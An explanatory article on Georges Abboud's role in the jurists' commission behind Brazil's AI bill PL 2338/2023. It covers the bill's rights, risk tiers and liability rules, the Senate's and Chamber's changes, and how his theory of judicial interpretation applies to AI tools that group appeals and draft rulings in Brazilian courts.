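# Georges Abboud on AI, fundamental rights and Brazil's AI bill

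## Georges Abboud and the 2022 commission of jurists

Georges Abboud is a Brazilian scholar of constitutional and procedural law and a practising lawyer. In 2022 he served on an 18-member commission that drafted a law on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Senate. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, used the draft as the basis of the AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The bill sorts AI systems by risk and gives rights to the people they affect. Abboud has also written, alone and with co-authors, about algorithms in judging and the regulation of digital platforms. The commission's draft was a compromise among its 18 members, so it is weak evidence of Abboud's own opinions compared with what he has written and said himself.

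### Career and books

Abboud took his master's degree and doctorate in law at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), where he teaches civil procedure. He also holds PUC-SP's *livre-docência*, a Brazilian academic qualification above the doctorate. He also teaches procedural and constitutional law at IDP, the Brazilian Institute for Teaching, Development and Research, in the Federal District. These details come from *Georges Abboud*, a profile by FAPESP, São Paulo's state research foundation, drawn from his Lattes CV, the online CV that Brazilian academics maintain themselves. IDP's undated faculty page, *Georges Abboud*, lists the field of his doctorate as diffuse and collective rights, the branch of law that covers interests shared by large groups, such as consumers. It also lists him as a founding member and academic director of the Brazilian Association of Procedural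 Law.

He has written more than a dozen books. FAPESP's list includes the sixth edition of *Processo Constitucional Brasileiro*, on constitutional procedure, and the second editions of *Direito Constitucional Pós-Moderno*, *Ativismo Judicial* (on judicial activism) and the annotated constitution *Constituição Federal Comentada*. He has also published four volumes of *Pareceres*. A *parecer* is a reasoned legal opinion, which parties to a dispute in Brazil often commission from a professor, so these volumes are part of his legal practice as much as his scholarship. He and Ricardo Campos, a Brazilian jurist who teaches in Frankfurt, were among the editors of *Fake News e Regulação*, a book on platform regulation.

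As a lawyer, Abboud works on complex litigation in public and private law and appears as an expert witness in international cases. *Warde announces a new partner*, an undated notice in the trade publication The Latin American Lawyer, reported that he was joining Warde Advogados to develop its constitutional procedure practice. FAPESP's profile, which includes figures from August 2025, does not name a firm. Neither the profiles nor the notice names a client, so they do not show whether he has acted for a company with a stake in AI or platform rules. They do show one tie to industry, his post as technical coordinator of the legal council of FIESP, the federation of industries of the state of São Paulo. Some of the businesses FIESP represents would have to follow an AI law, though holding this post does not show which rules he favours.

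### Congress, the courts and the call for jurists

Brazil's 1988 Constitution guarantees many fundamental rights, including equality, privacy, freedom of expression and due process. People can enforce them in court against the state and, in many cases, against private parties such as a bank or an employer. Congress added the protection of personal data to these rights in February 2022, days before the Senate set up its AI commission.

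The Supreme Federal Court (STF) has eleven justices. It is the final interpreter of the Constitution and can strike down a statute that violates it. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the administration and discipline of the courts and issues rules on how they work, including how they use AI, but it does not decide lawsuits.

An ordinary bill must pass both houses of Congress, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. It starts in one house and goes to the other for review. If the reviewing house amends it, the first house votes on the amendments. The finished text then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and Congress can override a veto. While a bill is in Congress, a *relator*, or rapporteur, may propose a *substitutivo*, a complete new text to replace one or more bills.

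The Senate wanted its jurists to provide material for a *substitutivo* of this kind. It had three AI bills before it: PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. The Chamber had already passed PL 21/2020. Its author, the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, told the commission's first meeting on 30 March 2022 that the bill was deliberately limited to principles, with no attempt to foresee everything, because its supporters wanted to leave room for Brazilian research, patents and companies.

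Congress often turns to jurists for advice on technical subjects. They have no vote, and politicians can change or drop what they propose. Senator Eduardo Gomes gave the official reason for the commission at its first meeting, saying that knowledge of Brazilian and foreign law would help members of Congress judge the bills on a more technical footing (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Danilo Doneda, a pioneer of data protection law in Brazil and a member of the commission, gave a different reason. He argued that Brazil's 2014 internet law (the Marco Civil da Internet) and its general data protection law (the LGPD) had both rested on concepts that years of debate had already settled. AI had no such concepts, so someone first had to work out which parts of the subject a law could usefully regulate.

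The commission also gave the Senate more time. At a hearing in May, James Görgen, an official at the Ministry of the Economy, welcomed the Senate's slower pace.

### How the commission worked

Pacheco created the jurists' commission on 17 February 2022. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice (the highest court on questions of federal statute), chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The other members were Abboud, Doneda, Ana Frazão, Bruno Bioni, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer, Wederson Siqueira, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Frederico D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente and Filipe Medon. Most were professors or practising lawyers. Wimmer worked at the national data protection authority, and D'Almeida and Pinheiro were on the Senate's staff.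 Computer scientists and engineers took part only as invited experts.

Frazão predicted on the first day that the members would agree about aims and disagree about means, and they did so in their opening statements. Wimmer wanted the law to leave space for codes of conduct and for rules that companies write alone or with the state. Keller replied, in effect, that specialists writing on the subject advise against self-regulation where fundamental rights are at stake, though she was willing to consider mixed arrangements for some sectors and levels of risk. Medon rejected a single rule of civil liability for all AI, arguing that different kinds of AI cause harm in different ways.

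The commission had 120 days, and an extension on 14 July gave it another 120. Twelve panels of experts spoke at public hearings on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May. Mendes counted about 60 guests and more than 20 hours of debate in her summary of 18 May, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). She reported wide agreement that a law made only of principles would not be enough, because principles can guide judges well enough but developers need concrete duties and procedures. Experts had also firmly criticised PL 21/2020 for making fault the main test of liability, since a victim would then have to prove what the developer did wrong. Some wanted a central authority to enforce the law, while others preferred to leave enforcement to each sector's existing regulators.

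Written comments followed, 102 of them, from companies, public bodies, universities, civil society groups and individuals. An international seminar on 9 and 10 June covered foreign proposals in seven panels. By then the members had divided the drafting among five subgroups:

- concepts, foundations and principles
- rights and governance rules
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment
- measures to encourage innovation
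- supervision and enforcement

Doneda, Wimmer, Keller, Bioni and Valente coordinated the subgroups, each of which proposed chapters of the 2022 draft. The draft had just over 40 articles and was part of a report of more than 900 pages. Cueva recounted this history on 6 December, the day of delivery, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

The members had approved the report five days earlier. According to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva asked whether anyone wished to comment, nobody did, and he then asked those in favour to remain as they were. There was no roll call. Mendes said afterwards that the text was unanimous, and that the members had not imagined they would manage it. Cueva thought it reflected a consensus, or at least the average of the opinions the commission had heard, and Mota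 Alves later called it a middle position too. A member could accept such a text while preferring something else on several points. The vote therefore ties Abboud to the 2022 draft as a whole, but we cannot infer from it which solutions he would have chosen alone.

### What Abboud did on the commission

Abboud set out his view on 30 March, when each member had about three minutes to speak. He considered new technologies the greatest challenge facing the state because they produce a *crise de estatalidade*, a crisis of statehood. He said that traditional ways of regulating and deciding often fail when the state applies them to these technologies, and that the state is often afraid to take on the subject at all. He saw the commission as an answer to that fear. In his view, it had a duty to the legislature, to the courts, because better work by the commission would lead to better judgments, and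 to Brazilian society, a large part of which he thought had felt the harms of technology more than the benefits that proper regulation could bring.

Abboud made a case for legislating but named no right, forbidden use or regulator, whereas Valente used her few minutes to raise a possible ban on facial recognition in policing. His most distinctive remark, about the courts, seems to assume that disputes over AI will reach judges whatever Congress does, and that a poor statute would only give them less guidance. At the hearing of 13 May, Mota Alves raised a similar worry about the Marco Civil. That law provides for sanctions but does not specify which body should apply them, and judges had begun to do so on their own initiative.

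Abboud's most visible task that same afternoon was moderating Panel 12, the last of the hearings. The official programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, lists him as the only moderator. The panel covered regulatory instruments for innovation, including codes of ethics, impact assessments and sandboxes, in which a regulator lets selected firms try out a new product under special rules for a limited time. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022), the official attendance record, lists six speakers from two universities, a competition law institute, the Ministry of the Economy, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Zetta, an association of financial technology companies.

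The speakers mostly wanted flexible rules. Marcela Mattiuzzo, of the competition law institute, said an impact assessment makes the developer produce information that a regulator would struggle to get, but costs too much to require for every system. Norberto Andrade of Meta wanted governments to test rules before enacting them, and described a Meta programme in which companies apply a mock law to their own products and report the results. Campos, Abboud's co-editor, argued that the state was regulating under uncertainty and knew less about the technology than the firms did. He recommended regulated self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules within procedures fixed by law.

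The sharpest exchange was about small companies. Campos feared that a compulsory preliminary risk assessment would keep a two-person start-up out of fields such as health, and suggested that a state-supported private agency take over the paperwork. Aranha, on the commission's side, objected that a high risk remains high regardless of who creates it. She favoured special treatment for small firms, provided it never compromised health, safety or human rights.

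According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Reunião 13/05/2022* (2022), Abboud gave Aranha the floor, invited the speakers to answer and took no side. Elsewhere in the session he mainly chaired, calling speakers and granting extra minutes, and he closed by saying that the hearings would help the commission draft better rules. The panel alone does not show that he shared the views of his guests, including Campos.

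Abboud does not speak in the minutes of 18 May, 1 December or 6 December, but his silence means little. Only Mendes, Cueva and a visiting senator spoke on 18 May. Ten of the 18 members said nothing at either December meeting, including Wimmer, Keller and Valente, who had each led a subgroup. The ten also include Doneda, who was ill on 1 December and had died by the 6th. Cueva explained on the day of delivery that the members had argued intensely in internal meetings and spoken very little in public ones, and Marques agreed.

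When Mendes gave her thanks on 1 December, she named the coordinators, D'Almeida and seven other members whom she praised for their very active part in the discussions and drafting. She did not name Abboud, Siqueira or Medon. The omission does not show that Abboud took no part, because Medon said at the same meeting that he had worked in a subgroup with Doneda, and Mendes herself added that absolutely everyone had worked on the report. Abboud was not a coordinator, and the minutes do not list the other members of each subgroup or connect him to a particular chapter of the draft.

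## Rights and risk levels in Brazil's AI bill

The 2022 draft gives rights to anyone an AI system affects, and it places heavier duties on companies and public bodies when the system is riskier. Mendes, the rapporteur, presented this design on 1 December 2022, at a meeting recorded in the Senado Federal's minutes. The article numbers below come from Pacheco (2023), *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the version he introduced as a bill. Its rights, prohibitions and liability rule match those Mendes described.

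### What the 2022 draft requires

A person affected by an AI system has six rights, whatever the system's risk level:

- **Information.** Before using the system or signing a contract, people must learn that it is automated, what it decides, who operates it and what kinds of personal data it uses (article 7).
- **Explanation.** They can ask for the main factors behind a particular decision, recommendation or prediction. The answer is free and due within 15 days, which the company can extend once by another 15 (article 8).
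- **Contestation.** They can challenge a result that has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests, including one based on unreliable statistical methods (article 9).
- **Human participation.** They can ask a person to step in or review such a result. If the company proves that this is impossible, it must find another effective way to reconsider the case (article 10). Where a decision is hard to reverse or could endanger life, a human must make the final determination (article 11).
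- **Non-discrimination.** This covers neutral-looking criteria that put a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification (articles 4 and 12).
- **Privacy and data protection**, under the existing laws.

People can enforce these rights before administrative bodies or in court, individually or collectively.

The duties depend on the system's risk level. The provider, which develops the system, classifies it before putting it on the market or into service. Article 14 prohibits three uses as excessive risk. The first is subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their health or safety. The second is exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or disabled people, to lead them to such harm. The third is "social scoring", in which the state gives people a universal score for their behaviour or personality and uses it to decide their access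 to goods, services or public policies. This last ban applies only to scoring that is "illegitimate or disproportionate", which is open to argument, and it does not cover private companies.

The high-risk list in article 17 has fourteen entries, including critical infrastructure, access to education, hiring and the management of workers, essential services, credit scoring, the administration of justice, autonomous vehicles, health care, biometric identification, policing and border control. Mendes said the commission meant the list to be definite, so that a provider could check whether its system was on it. The supervisory authority could add to the list only after public consultation, a hearing and a regulatory impact study.

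All providers and operators (an operator is anyone who uses the system in a non-personal activity) must be transparent, manage data to prevent bias and keep their systems secure. For a high-risk system, they must also document how they built it, log its operation automatically, test its accuracy and robustness, and make its results explainable. The people who supervise the system must be able to overrule it or switch it off, and must know that humans tend to trust automated results too much.

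A high-risk system also needs an algorithmic impact assessment, which covers its foreseeable harms, their likelihood and severity, and what the company has done to reduce them. The assessors must be functionally independent. The company sends the assessment to the authority and publishes the conclusions, leaving out trade secrets. Public bodies have extra duties, including holding a public hearing before they use a high-risk system. If they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment, they must stop using the system.

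The draft lets the executive branch choose the authority. Mendes said that someone had to receive the assessments, update the high-risk list and check compliance, and that centralised governance was essential for legal certainty. The authority would coordinate with sector regulators. It could suspend a system or fine a private company up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement.

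Liability also depends on the system's risk level. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems it is strict, so the victim must prove the harm and its cause but not fault. The provider and operator are each liable for their share of the damage. For other systems, the bill presumes fault unless the company disproves it. A company is not liable if it proves that it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable outside event was the sole cause of the harm. Consumers keep the stricter protection of the Consumer Protection Code, under which suppliers are jointly liable.

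### Why join rights to risk levels?

Mendes called Brazil a deeply unequal society with structural racism, and said the commission had therefore paid special attention to equality and discrimination. She also thought that reducing these risks would give companies more legal certainty.

The way systems are classified provides another argument for universal rights. Under a pure risk model, a person's protection depends on the system's category, which the provider picks first and has an incentive to set low. Even an honest provider can only consult the list as it stands, and the list will miss things. For example, it includes credit scoring but not car insurance pricing, although "essential services" might be read to cover it. A driver who gets an absurd quote because of wrong data has much the same complaint as someone refused a loan. With universal rights, the driver can ask for an explanation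 and a review without first proving that the pricing system belongs in a higher risk category.

This driver would still have some protection under a pure risk model. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, already lets people request the review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. But it does not guarantee human review, and a company can argue that an employee took part in the decision. The universal rights in the 2022 draft would close those gaps, which is a real gain but a smaller one than it first seems.

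Article 8 could burden companies whose AI systems are harmless. Articles 9 and 10 limit contestation and human review to results that matter, so nobody could demand a human review of a film recommendation. Article 8 has no such threshold. Read literally, it lets anyone affected by a recommendation ask for its logic, data and main factors, and the company has to answer within 15 days for free. A large streaming service could automate its answers, but a small company with a harmless product could find the requests a nuisance, and users would seem to gain little. Giving article 8 the same threshold as articles 9 and 10 would fix most of this without tying the right to a risk list.

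### Too heavy or too weak?

Industry's main complaint is that the bill is burdensome. Brasil de Fato reported in December 2024 that the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta were resisting it. The IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, similarly criticized the July 2024 version as a model of "extreme complexity". It argued that rules tied to technical standards soon become obsolete, and preferred general principles with quick enforcement.

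The 2022 draft addresses some of this by limiting its heaviest duties to the listed uses and letting the authority set easier conditions for small companies and start-ups. Companies could also write codes of good practice, and following one would count in their favour if the authority considered a sanction. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, wrote that the lack of a specific framework creates legal uncertainty for companies, and called for clear regulation that promotes innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. None of this resolves Campos's worry about tiny health start-ups, whose products would be high risk from the first day. The only reply to that worry is Aranha's argument that the risk is the same whoever creates it.

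Civil society groups had the opposite worry, and Mendes said that many of them had written to the commission asking it to ban particular uses. Police use of facial recognition was the most contested, and Brazilian campaigners have called for a complete ban on it. *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), by the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, warned that AI systems will perpetuate structural discrimination and racist perspectives unless their makers build in transparency and diversity from the design stage.

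The 2022 draft restricts police facial recognition but does not ban it. Article 15 allows continuous remote identification in public spaces only if Congress passes a specific federal law and a judge authorises it for an individual criminal case. The police could then use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress. An officer would have to check each match before acting on it. Article 12 also forbids any system that may cause unlawful discrimination, which supporters can cite as a fourth prohibition.

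These limits are serious, but they do not fully resolve the critics' objections. A two-year maximum covers many crimes. A camera has to scan everybody's face to find one suspect, so a judge's order in one case still exposes thousands of people unconnected to it.

### What the Senate changed

Eduardo Gomes was the bill's rapporteur in the Senate. A temporary committee postponed its vote in July 2024 and approved his new text on 5 December, after a deal between government and opposition. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had removed some passages to get that deal, amid a dispute over whether AI systems should have to respect "information integrity". The full Senate approved the text five days later. Four senators, Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta, voted against it, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

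| | 2022 draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | All six for anyone affected, whatever the risk | Information, non-discrimination and privacy for everyone; explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems |
| Prohibited uses | Three | Adds predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, systems that enable child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons, and live biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions |
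| Content recommendation | Not on the high-risk list | Not on the high-risk list |
| Liability | Strict for high and excessive risk, presumed fault otherwise | Existing rules of the Civil Code, the Consumer Protection Code and special laws |
| Authority | The executive branch chooses one | A national system of regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD) |
| Copyright | An exception for text and data mining by research bodies, journalists, museums, archives and libraries | Developers disclose the protected works they used; rights holders can refuse the use of their works or seek payment |

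The Senate's largest change was to the rights. It kept a core set at every risk level but limited the three rights that let someone challenge a result to high-risk systems. The car insurance customer would still learn that a machine set the price. To get the reasons or a human review, the customer would have to show that the system was high risk or rely on the LGPD. This addresses industry's complaint about harmless systems but brings back the problem of people affected by systems missing from the high-risk list.

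The jurists' 2022 draft did not list social media algorithms as high risk. Later Senate versions did list large-scale content recommendation systems designed to keep people online, but Gomes removed them during negotiations in December 2024.

The Senate moved closer to civil society's position on prohibitions. It added bans and listed live biometric identification among the prohibited uses. But the exceptions include serving arrest warrants and recapturing fugitives, which are everyday reasons for police to want live biometric identification. The ban may therefore change less in practice than its place on the list of prohibited uses suggests.

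### A job application under both texts

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software puts one woman near the bottom because she spent two years out of work after having a child. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the operator.

Under the 2022 draft, the provider must classify the system before selling it. It is high risk because recruitment is on the draft's list of high-risk uses. The provider and the retailer must document and test the system, log its operation, check the data for bias and assess its impact. Before she applies, the applicant must be told that software will rank her, which kinds of data it uses and what part humans play in the decision.

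After the rejection, the applicant can ask why. The answer should give the main factors, including the gap in her employment, and where appropriate how much each one counted. She can correct wrong data, contest the ranking and ask for a person to review it. She can also argue indirect discrimination, because a rule against career gaps looks neutral but disadvantages mothers more. The retailer would then have to show a reasonable and legitimate purpose for the rule. If she succeeds, she gets a fair review but not necessarily the job. If she sues for damages, she does not need to prove fault but must prove that the ranking caused her a loss, which could be difficult if two hundred people applied.

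Under the Senate text, recruitment is still high risk, so she keeps all of these rights and the companies must still do an impact assessment. Three things change. First, the preliminary classification becomes optional for most systems but stays mandatory for general-purpose and generative AI, so fewer companies may record early on that their product is high risk.

Second, the Senate text excludes systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do not influence the decision. A program that converts CVs to a standard format should clearly be exempt. But the retailer might argue that its managers read every application and used the ranking only as a convenience. If a regulator or judge accepted this, the applicant would lose her rights to an explanation, to contest the ranking and to human review. Under the 2022 draft, the same finding would have relieved the companies of some duties but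 left her rights intact.

Third, she can no longer count on strict liability. A judge would choose the liability rule under existing law, taking into account how autonomous and risky the system is. The judge must shift the burden of proof to the companies if she is in a weak position to prove her case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively hard. She might well get the same result, but she would have to argue for it. Consumer law is unlikely to help, since a job applicant is not buying anything from the retailer.

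### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent its text to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. In April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 members, plus one rotating seat, to report on it (Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025)). Luísa Canziani chaired the committee and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. Their work plan set out hearings, then a report, then debate and a vote (Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025)). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a digital rights organisation, counted 12 committee hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025. The committee was still gathering opinions on 24 November, at a seminar in Fortaleza that Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised for it in *Informação Técnica*.

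In early June 2026, Motta hoped to get the text through the committee by 9 June and to the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June, he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Talking to the Senate first made sense because senators could reject the Chamber's amendments.

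That month Ribeiro decided to keep incentives for data centres out of the AI bill, although he supported them (Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a different bill on the rights of AI consumers. It includes transparency duties, audits against algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese (2026), in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*). If it became law, it could restore some of the consumer protections that the Senate text removed.

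By mid-July, Congress had postponed the AI bill vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). On 1 October, the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). News coverage from then until early December does not appear to record a vote, so the bill is probably still in the Chamber and the Senate text is not law.

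### Abboud's own statements on the bill

Outside his work on courts and platforms, Abboud's only known remarks on what an AI law should do date from 30 March 2022, eight months before the commission finished its draft. His point about the harms of technology is a reason to regulate, but it would support either a pure risk model or one with universal rights. There is no known statement by Abboud on the finished draft, the AI bill, the Senate text or the Chamber's proposed changes.

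## Algorithms and judicial decisions

Abboud has written far more about how judges should decide than about the AI bill. He holds that neither a statute nor a binding ruling contains the answer to a future case, so a judge must interpret it each time and justify the result. If he is right, this limits what a court can hand over to software. He developed much of this theory with Lenio Streck, a Brazilian legal philosopher. Their joint texts concern binding rulings, so applying them to AI requires further argument.

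### Text, norm and discretion

Abboud distinguishes the text of a law from the norm, the rule that decides a case. He draws on the German legal theorist Friedrich Müller, for whom the text is only a starting point and the judge builds the norm by reading it together with the relevant facts. For example, the STF allows the police to handcuff a prisoner only if the prisoner resists or there is a well-founded fear of escape or danger. To decide whether a sick man of seventy may be handcuffed in a guarded courtroom, the judge has to read that text together with facts about the guards, the exits and the man's past conduct, and the answer the judge reaches is the norm.

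The handcuffs rule is a *súmula vinculante*, a short numbered statement by the STF that binds the lower courts. Streck and Abboud (2016), in *O NCPC e os precedentes*, argue that nobody can apply such a statement mechanically. The jurist Fredie Didier had called the handcuffs rule badly drafted and wanted a better technique for writing these texts. Streck and Abboud reply that no wording is precise enough to settle future cases. In their view, Brazilian lawyers once expected the statute to contain every answer and now expect the higher courts to supply them.

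They overstate this a little, because a 15-day deadline leaves much less room for doubt than "well-founded fear". But someone still has to decide when the 15 days began, so the weaker version of their claim holds.

A precedent in a common-law country such as England differs from a *súmula*. The court decides one dispute, and later judges work out which part of its reasoning binds them. Streck and Abboud (2014) insist on this difference in *O que é isto*, a book on precedent, though they think both precedents and *súmulas* need interpretation. In the 2016 article they add that a precedent can cover one case but not another that resembles the original more closely. If a court orders an airline to compensate a passenger because it cancelled a flight without warning, the same reasoning could cover a coach company that cancelled a trip without warning, but not an airline that cancelled because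 its airport had just flooded.

Streck and Abboud object to judicial discretion because they don't think interpretation leaves judges free to decide as they like. If a health plan must cover "necessary" treatment, for example, a judge who believes in discretion may think the word allows a ruling for either side and pick the fairer one. Streck and Abboud want the judge to find the answer that fits earlier decisions and the principles behind them, and never to fall back on personal conscience. The judge may depart from an earlier result, but only after testing whether its justification holds up. However, two careful judges can disagree about which answer fits best, and then it is hard to see how their choice differs from discretion.

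Before a court applies a binding ruling, both sides must have the chance to argue about how it applies to their case. Streck and Abboud derive this requirement from article 10 of the 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, which forbids judges to decide on grounds the parties could not discuss.

### From binding rulings to AI

The 2016 article supplies three premises for an argument about AI:

1. A legal text does not contain the solution to a future case.
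2. A judge must therefore interpret it in light of the facts and give reasons for the result.
3. The parties must be able to argue about that interpretation before the judge decides.

The article does not mention AI, so what follows extends its argument. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, describe today's dominant kind of AI as imitating human reasoning statistically, through correlations in large amounts of data. (Luís Roberto Barroso is a former president of the STF and the CNJ.) Such a system may reproduce patterns from past rulings without testing whether those rulings were right. If courts used to treat some group of litigants worse, the system may repeat that bias, which conflicts with the judge's duty to test earlier results. Opacity conflicts with the parties' right to be heard, because a party cannot argue against a criterion that nobody can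 state.

The statistical step is the weakest part of the argument, because current language models can often identify the fact that makes a case different and explain it clearly in writing, whatever their method. The argument is stronger if it rests on who must answer for the interpretation, since the parties can address a judge and a higher court can correct the judge's decision.

Two texts on AI in court come from people close to Abboud. Streck alone wrote *Um robô pode julgar?* ("Can a robot judge?"), published in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a collection by Cadip, the São Paulo state court's public law centre. The other is Freitas's master's dissertation at PUC-SP, *O uso de inteligência artificial em processos judiciais no Brasil* (2022). Freitas accepts AI for support tasks that involve no decision but opposes letting it judge. He argues that a machine understands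 nothing, that litigants have a constitutional right to be heard by a judge, and that a robot judge would have power without responsibility. Abboud sat on the examining panel, and Freitas thanks him for reading suggestions and corrections, but examiners do not have to share a candidate's conclusions, so the dissertation is poor evidence of what Abboud thinks.

### AI in the Brazilian courts

Brazilian courts had 140 AI projects in development or use, 26% more than in 2022, according to 2024 reports cited by Mozetic (2025) in *Inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*. The count includes both pilots and working tools, so it is a poor measure of how many rulings AI has influenced.

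The main reason for this interest is the backlog. At the end of 2024 the courts had more than 80 million pending cases, and about 39 million new ones had arrived during the year, as Barroso and Mello report from CNJ statistics. The average case took four years. According to Mozetic, the courts have about 18,000 judges and 275,000 staff, so each judge receives on average more than 2,100 new cases a year, or about ten every working day. The backlog remained this large even though the courts decided more cases than they received in 2024.

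Nobody in charge of these courts is proposing that AI replace judges. The practical questions are about tools that sort cases or write drafts. Press reports wrongly said that Estonia, the best-known foreign example, was using AI to decide small claims. Freitas notes that the Estonian justice ministry denied this in February 2022.

### A tool that groups appeals by topic

The STF began using a system called Victor in 2018 to sort appeals by topic. VictorIA, which followed in 2023, groups cases with similar texts. Grouping is useful because a higher court can settle a repeated question once, while the other cases wait, and then apply the answer to all of them.

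Suppose 4,000 appeals concern whether a health plan can refuse to cover a drug that is missing from the regulator's list when a listed drug works just as well. One appellant is allergic to the listed drug. Her appeal uses much the same words as the others, so the software groups it with them. Unless someone notices the allergy, she will have to wait for the group's decision and will lose along with the other appellants.

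The tool writes no rulings, so it seems not to affect the duty to give reasons. Under Freitas's distinction, it would probably count as a harmless support task. Streck and Abboud's point about resemblance suggests otherwise, though they do not apply it to software. If a closer match can fall outside a precedent, deciding which cases belong together is already part of applying the law. Similar wording is a useful clue, but someone still has to ask whether the same reasoning covers each case.

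The appellant has a reasonable way to contest the grouping. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, the court must notify her that it has suspended her case, and she can ask for the case to proceed by showing that it raises a different question. If a judge considers the allergy and gives her a reasoned answer, the court has met the theory's requirements.

The opposite error, leaving out an appeal that belongs in the group, is harder to catch. It may happen because the lawyer described the problem in unusual terms. The appellant gets no notice of the omission and may lose on a question that 4,000 others win. Courts could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the ungrouped appeals by hand.

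### A tool that drafts a ruling

A language model might draft the decision in the allergic woman's appeal for a judge to sign. If the draft applied the binding ruling just because her drug is not on the list and a listed alternative exists, that would be the mechanical application that Streck and Abboud criticise. It would also be unlawful, even if a person had written it. The Constitution makes a judgment void if it lacks reasons. The Code also requires judges to show why a case fits any binding ruling they cite, and to answer any argument that could change the result.

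A better model would address the allergy, perhaps by explaining that her medical report shows only a mild reaction, which a doctor can manage. On paper, this draft gives proper reasons. If the judge reads the report, considers the point and agrees, it is hard to see what objection the theory could support. Judges already sign texts that their aides have drafted.

If the judge only skims the draft, the ruling contains reasons that nobody with authority has weighed. Streck and Abboud hold that interpretation is the judge's job, so this should count as a failure even if the result is correct, though that is again an inference from their general theory. The appellant could not detect the problem by reading the ruling, because the signed text would be identical if the judge had weighed the draft's reasons.

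Opacity matters less here than with grouping, because she can read the stated reasons and challenge them on appeal without knowing how the model produced them. The greater danger is omission. If the model also summarises the file and leaves out the allergy, a judge who relies on the summary won't learn of it. She can ask the court to correct the omission, but her motion goes back to the same judge, who may use the same software to read it.

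### Are human judges any better?

Defenders of these tools can point out that judges are inconsistent too. Two people with the same claim may get opposite results because different judges heard their cases, and a judge's written reasons do not always reveal what led to the decision. Streck and Abboud largely share this complaint. They want courts to treat everyone alike, and they condemn judges who depart from earlier decisions on grounds of conscience. A tool that alerted judges when they were contradicting their own recent decisions would serve their theory well.

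They ask for more than consistent results, since a court that overlooks 300 allergies in the same way is also consistent. They want each decision to fit the reasoning behind the earlier ones. Different judges can reason poorly in different ways, but a widely used model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases, and a higher court might take it for settled opinion.

The backlog is the harder objection to answer. A judge with ten new cases a day cannot think deeply about each one, and a person who waits four years for a well-reasoned judgment has also suffered an injustice. The 2016 article requires interpretation in every case but does not discuss caseloads or how judges should divide their attention. One could reply that software should free up time for cases in which a party claims their situation is different. That works only if courts spend the saved time on those cases, and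 the pressure to close cases gives them a reason not to.

The comparison also depends on what AI replaces. A model may be no worse than an aide who pastes in last year's template, and it might notice a fact the aide missed, such as an allergy. In that case, an absolute ban on AI drafts would protect a standard that courts already often fail to meet. The theory supports testing whether judges engage with the drafts more than it supports a ban. For instance, a court could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many its judges catch.

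### The CNJ's rules and the 2022 draft

The CNJ first issued rules on AI in the courts in 2020, in Resolution 332. Generative AI made them look dated. The CNJ set up a working group in November 2023, held a public hearing in September 2024 and approved a replacement on 18 February 2025 (CNJ, 2025). The replacement became CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025).

The new rules let generative AI draft rulings. The judge must interpret, check and revise the draft and remains fully responsible for the decision, according to Itabira Online, a local news site. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the CNJ member who oversaw the drafting, promised that nobody would be judged by a robot. Cadip adds that the resolution requires continuous human supervision and transparent, auditable AI systems.

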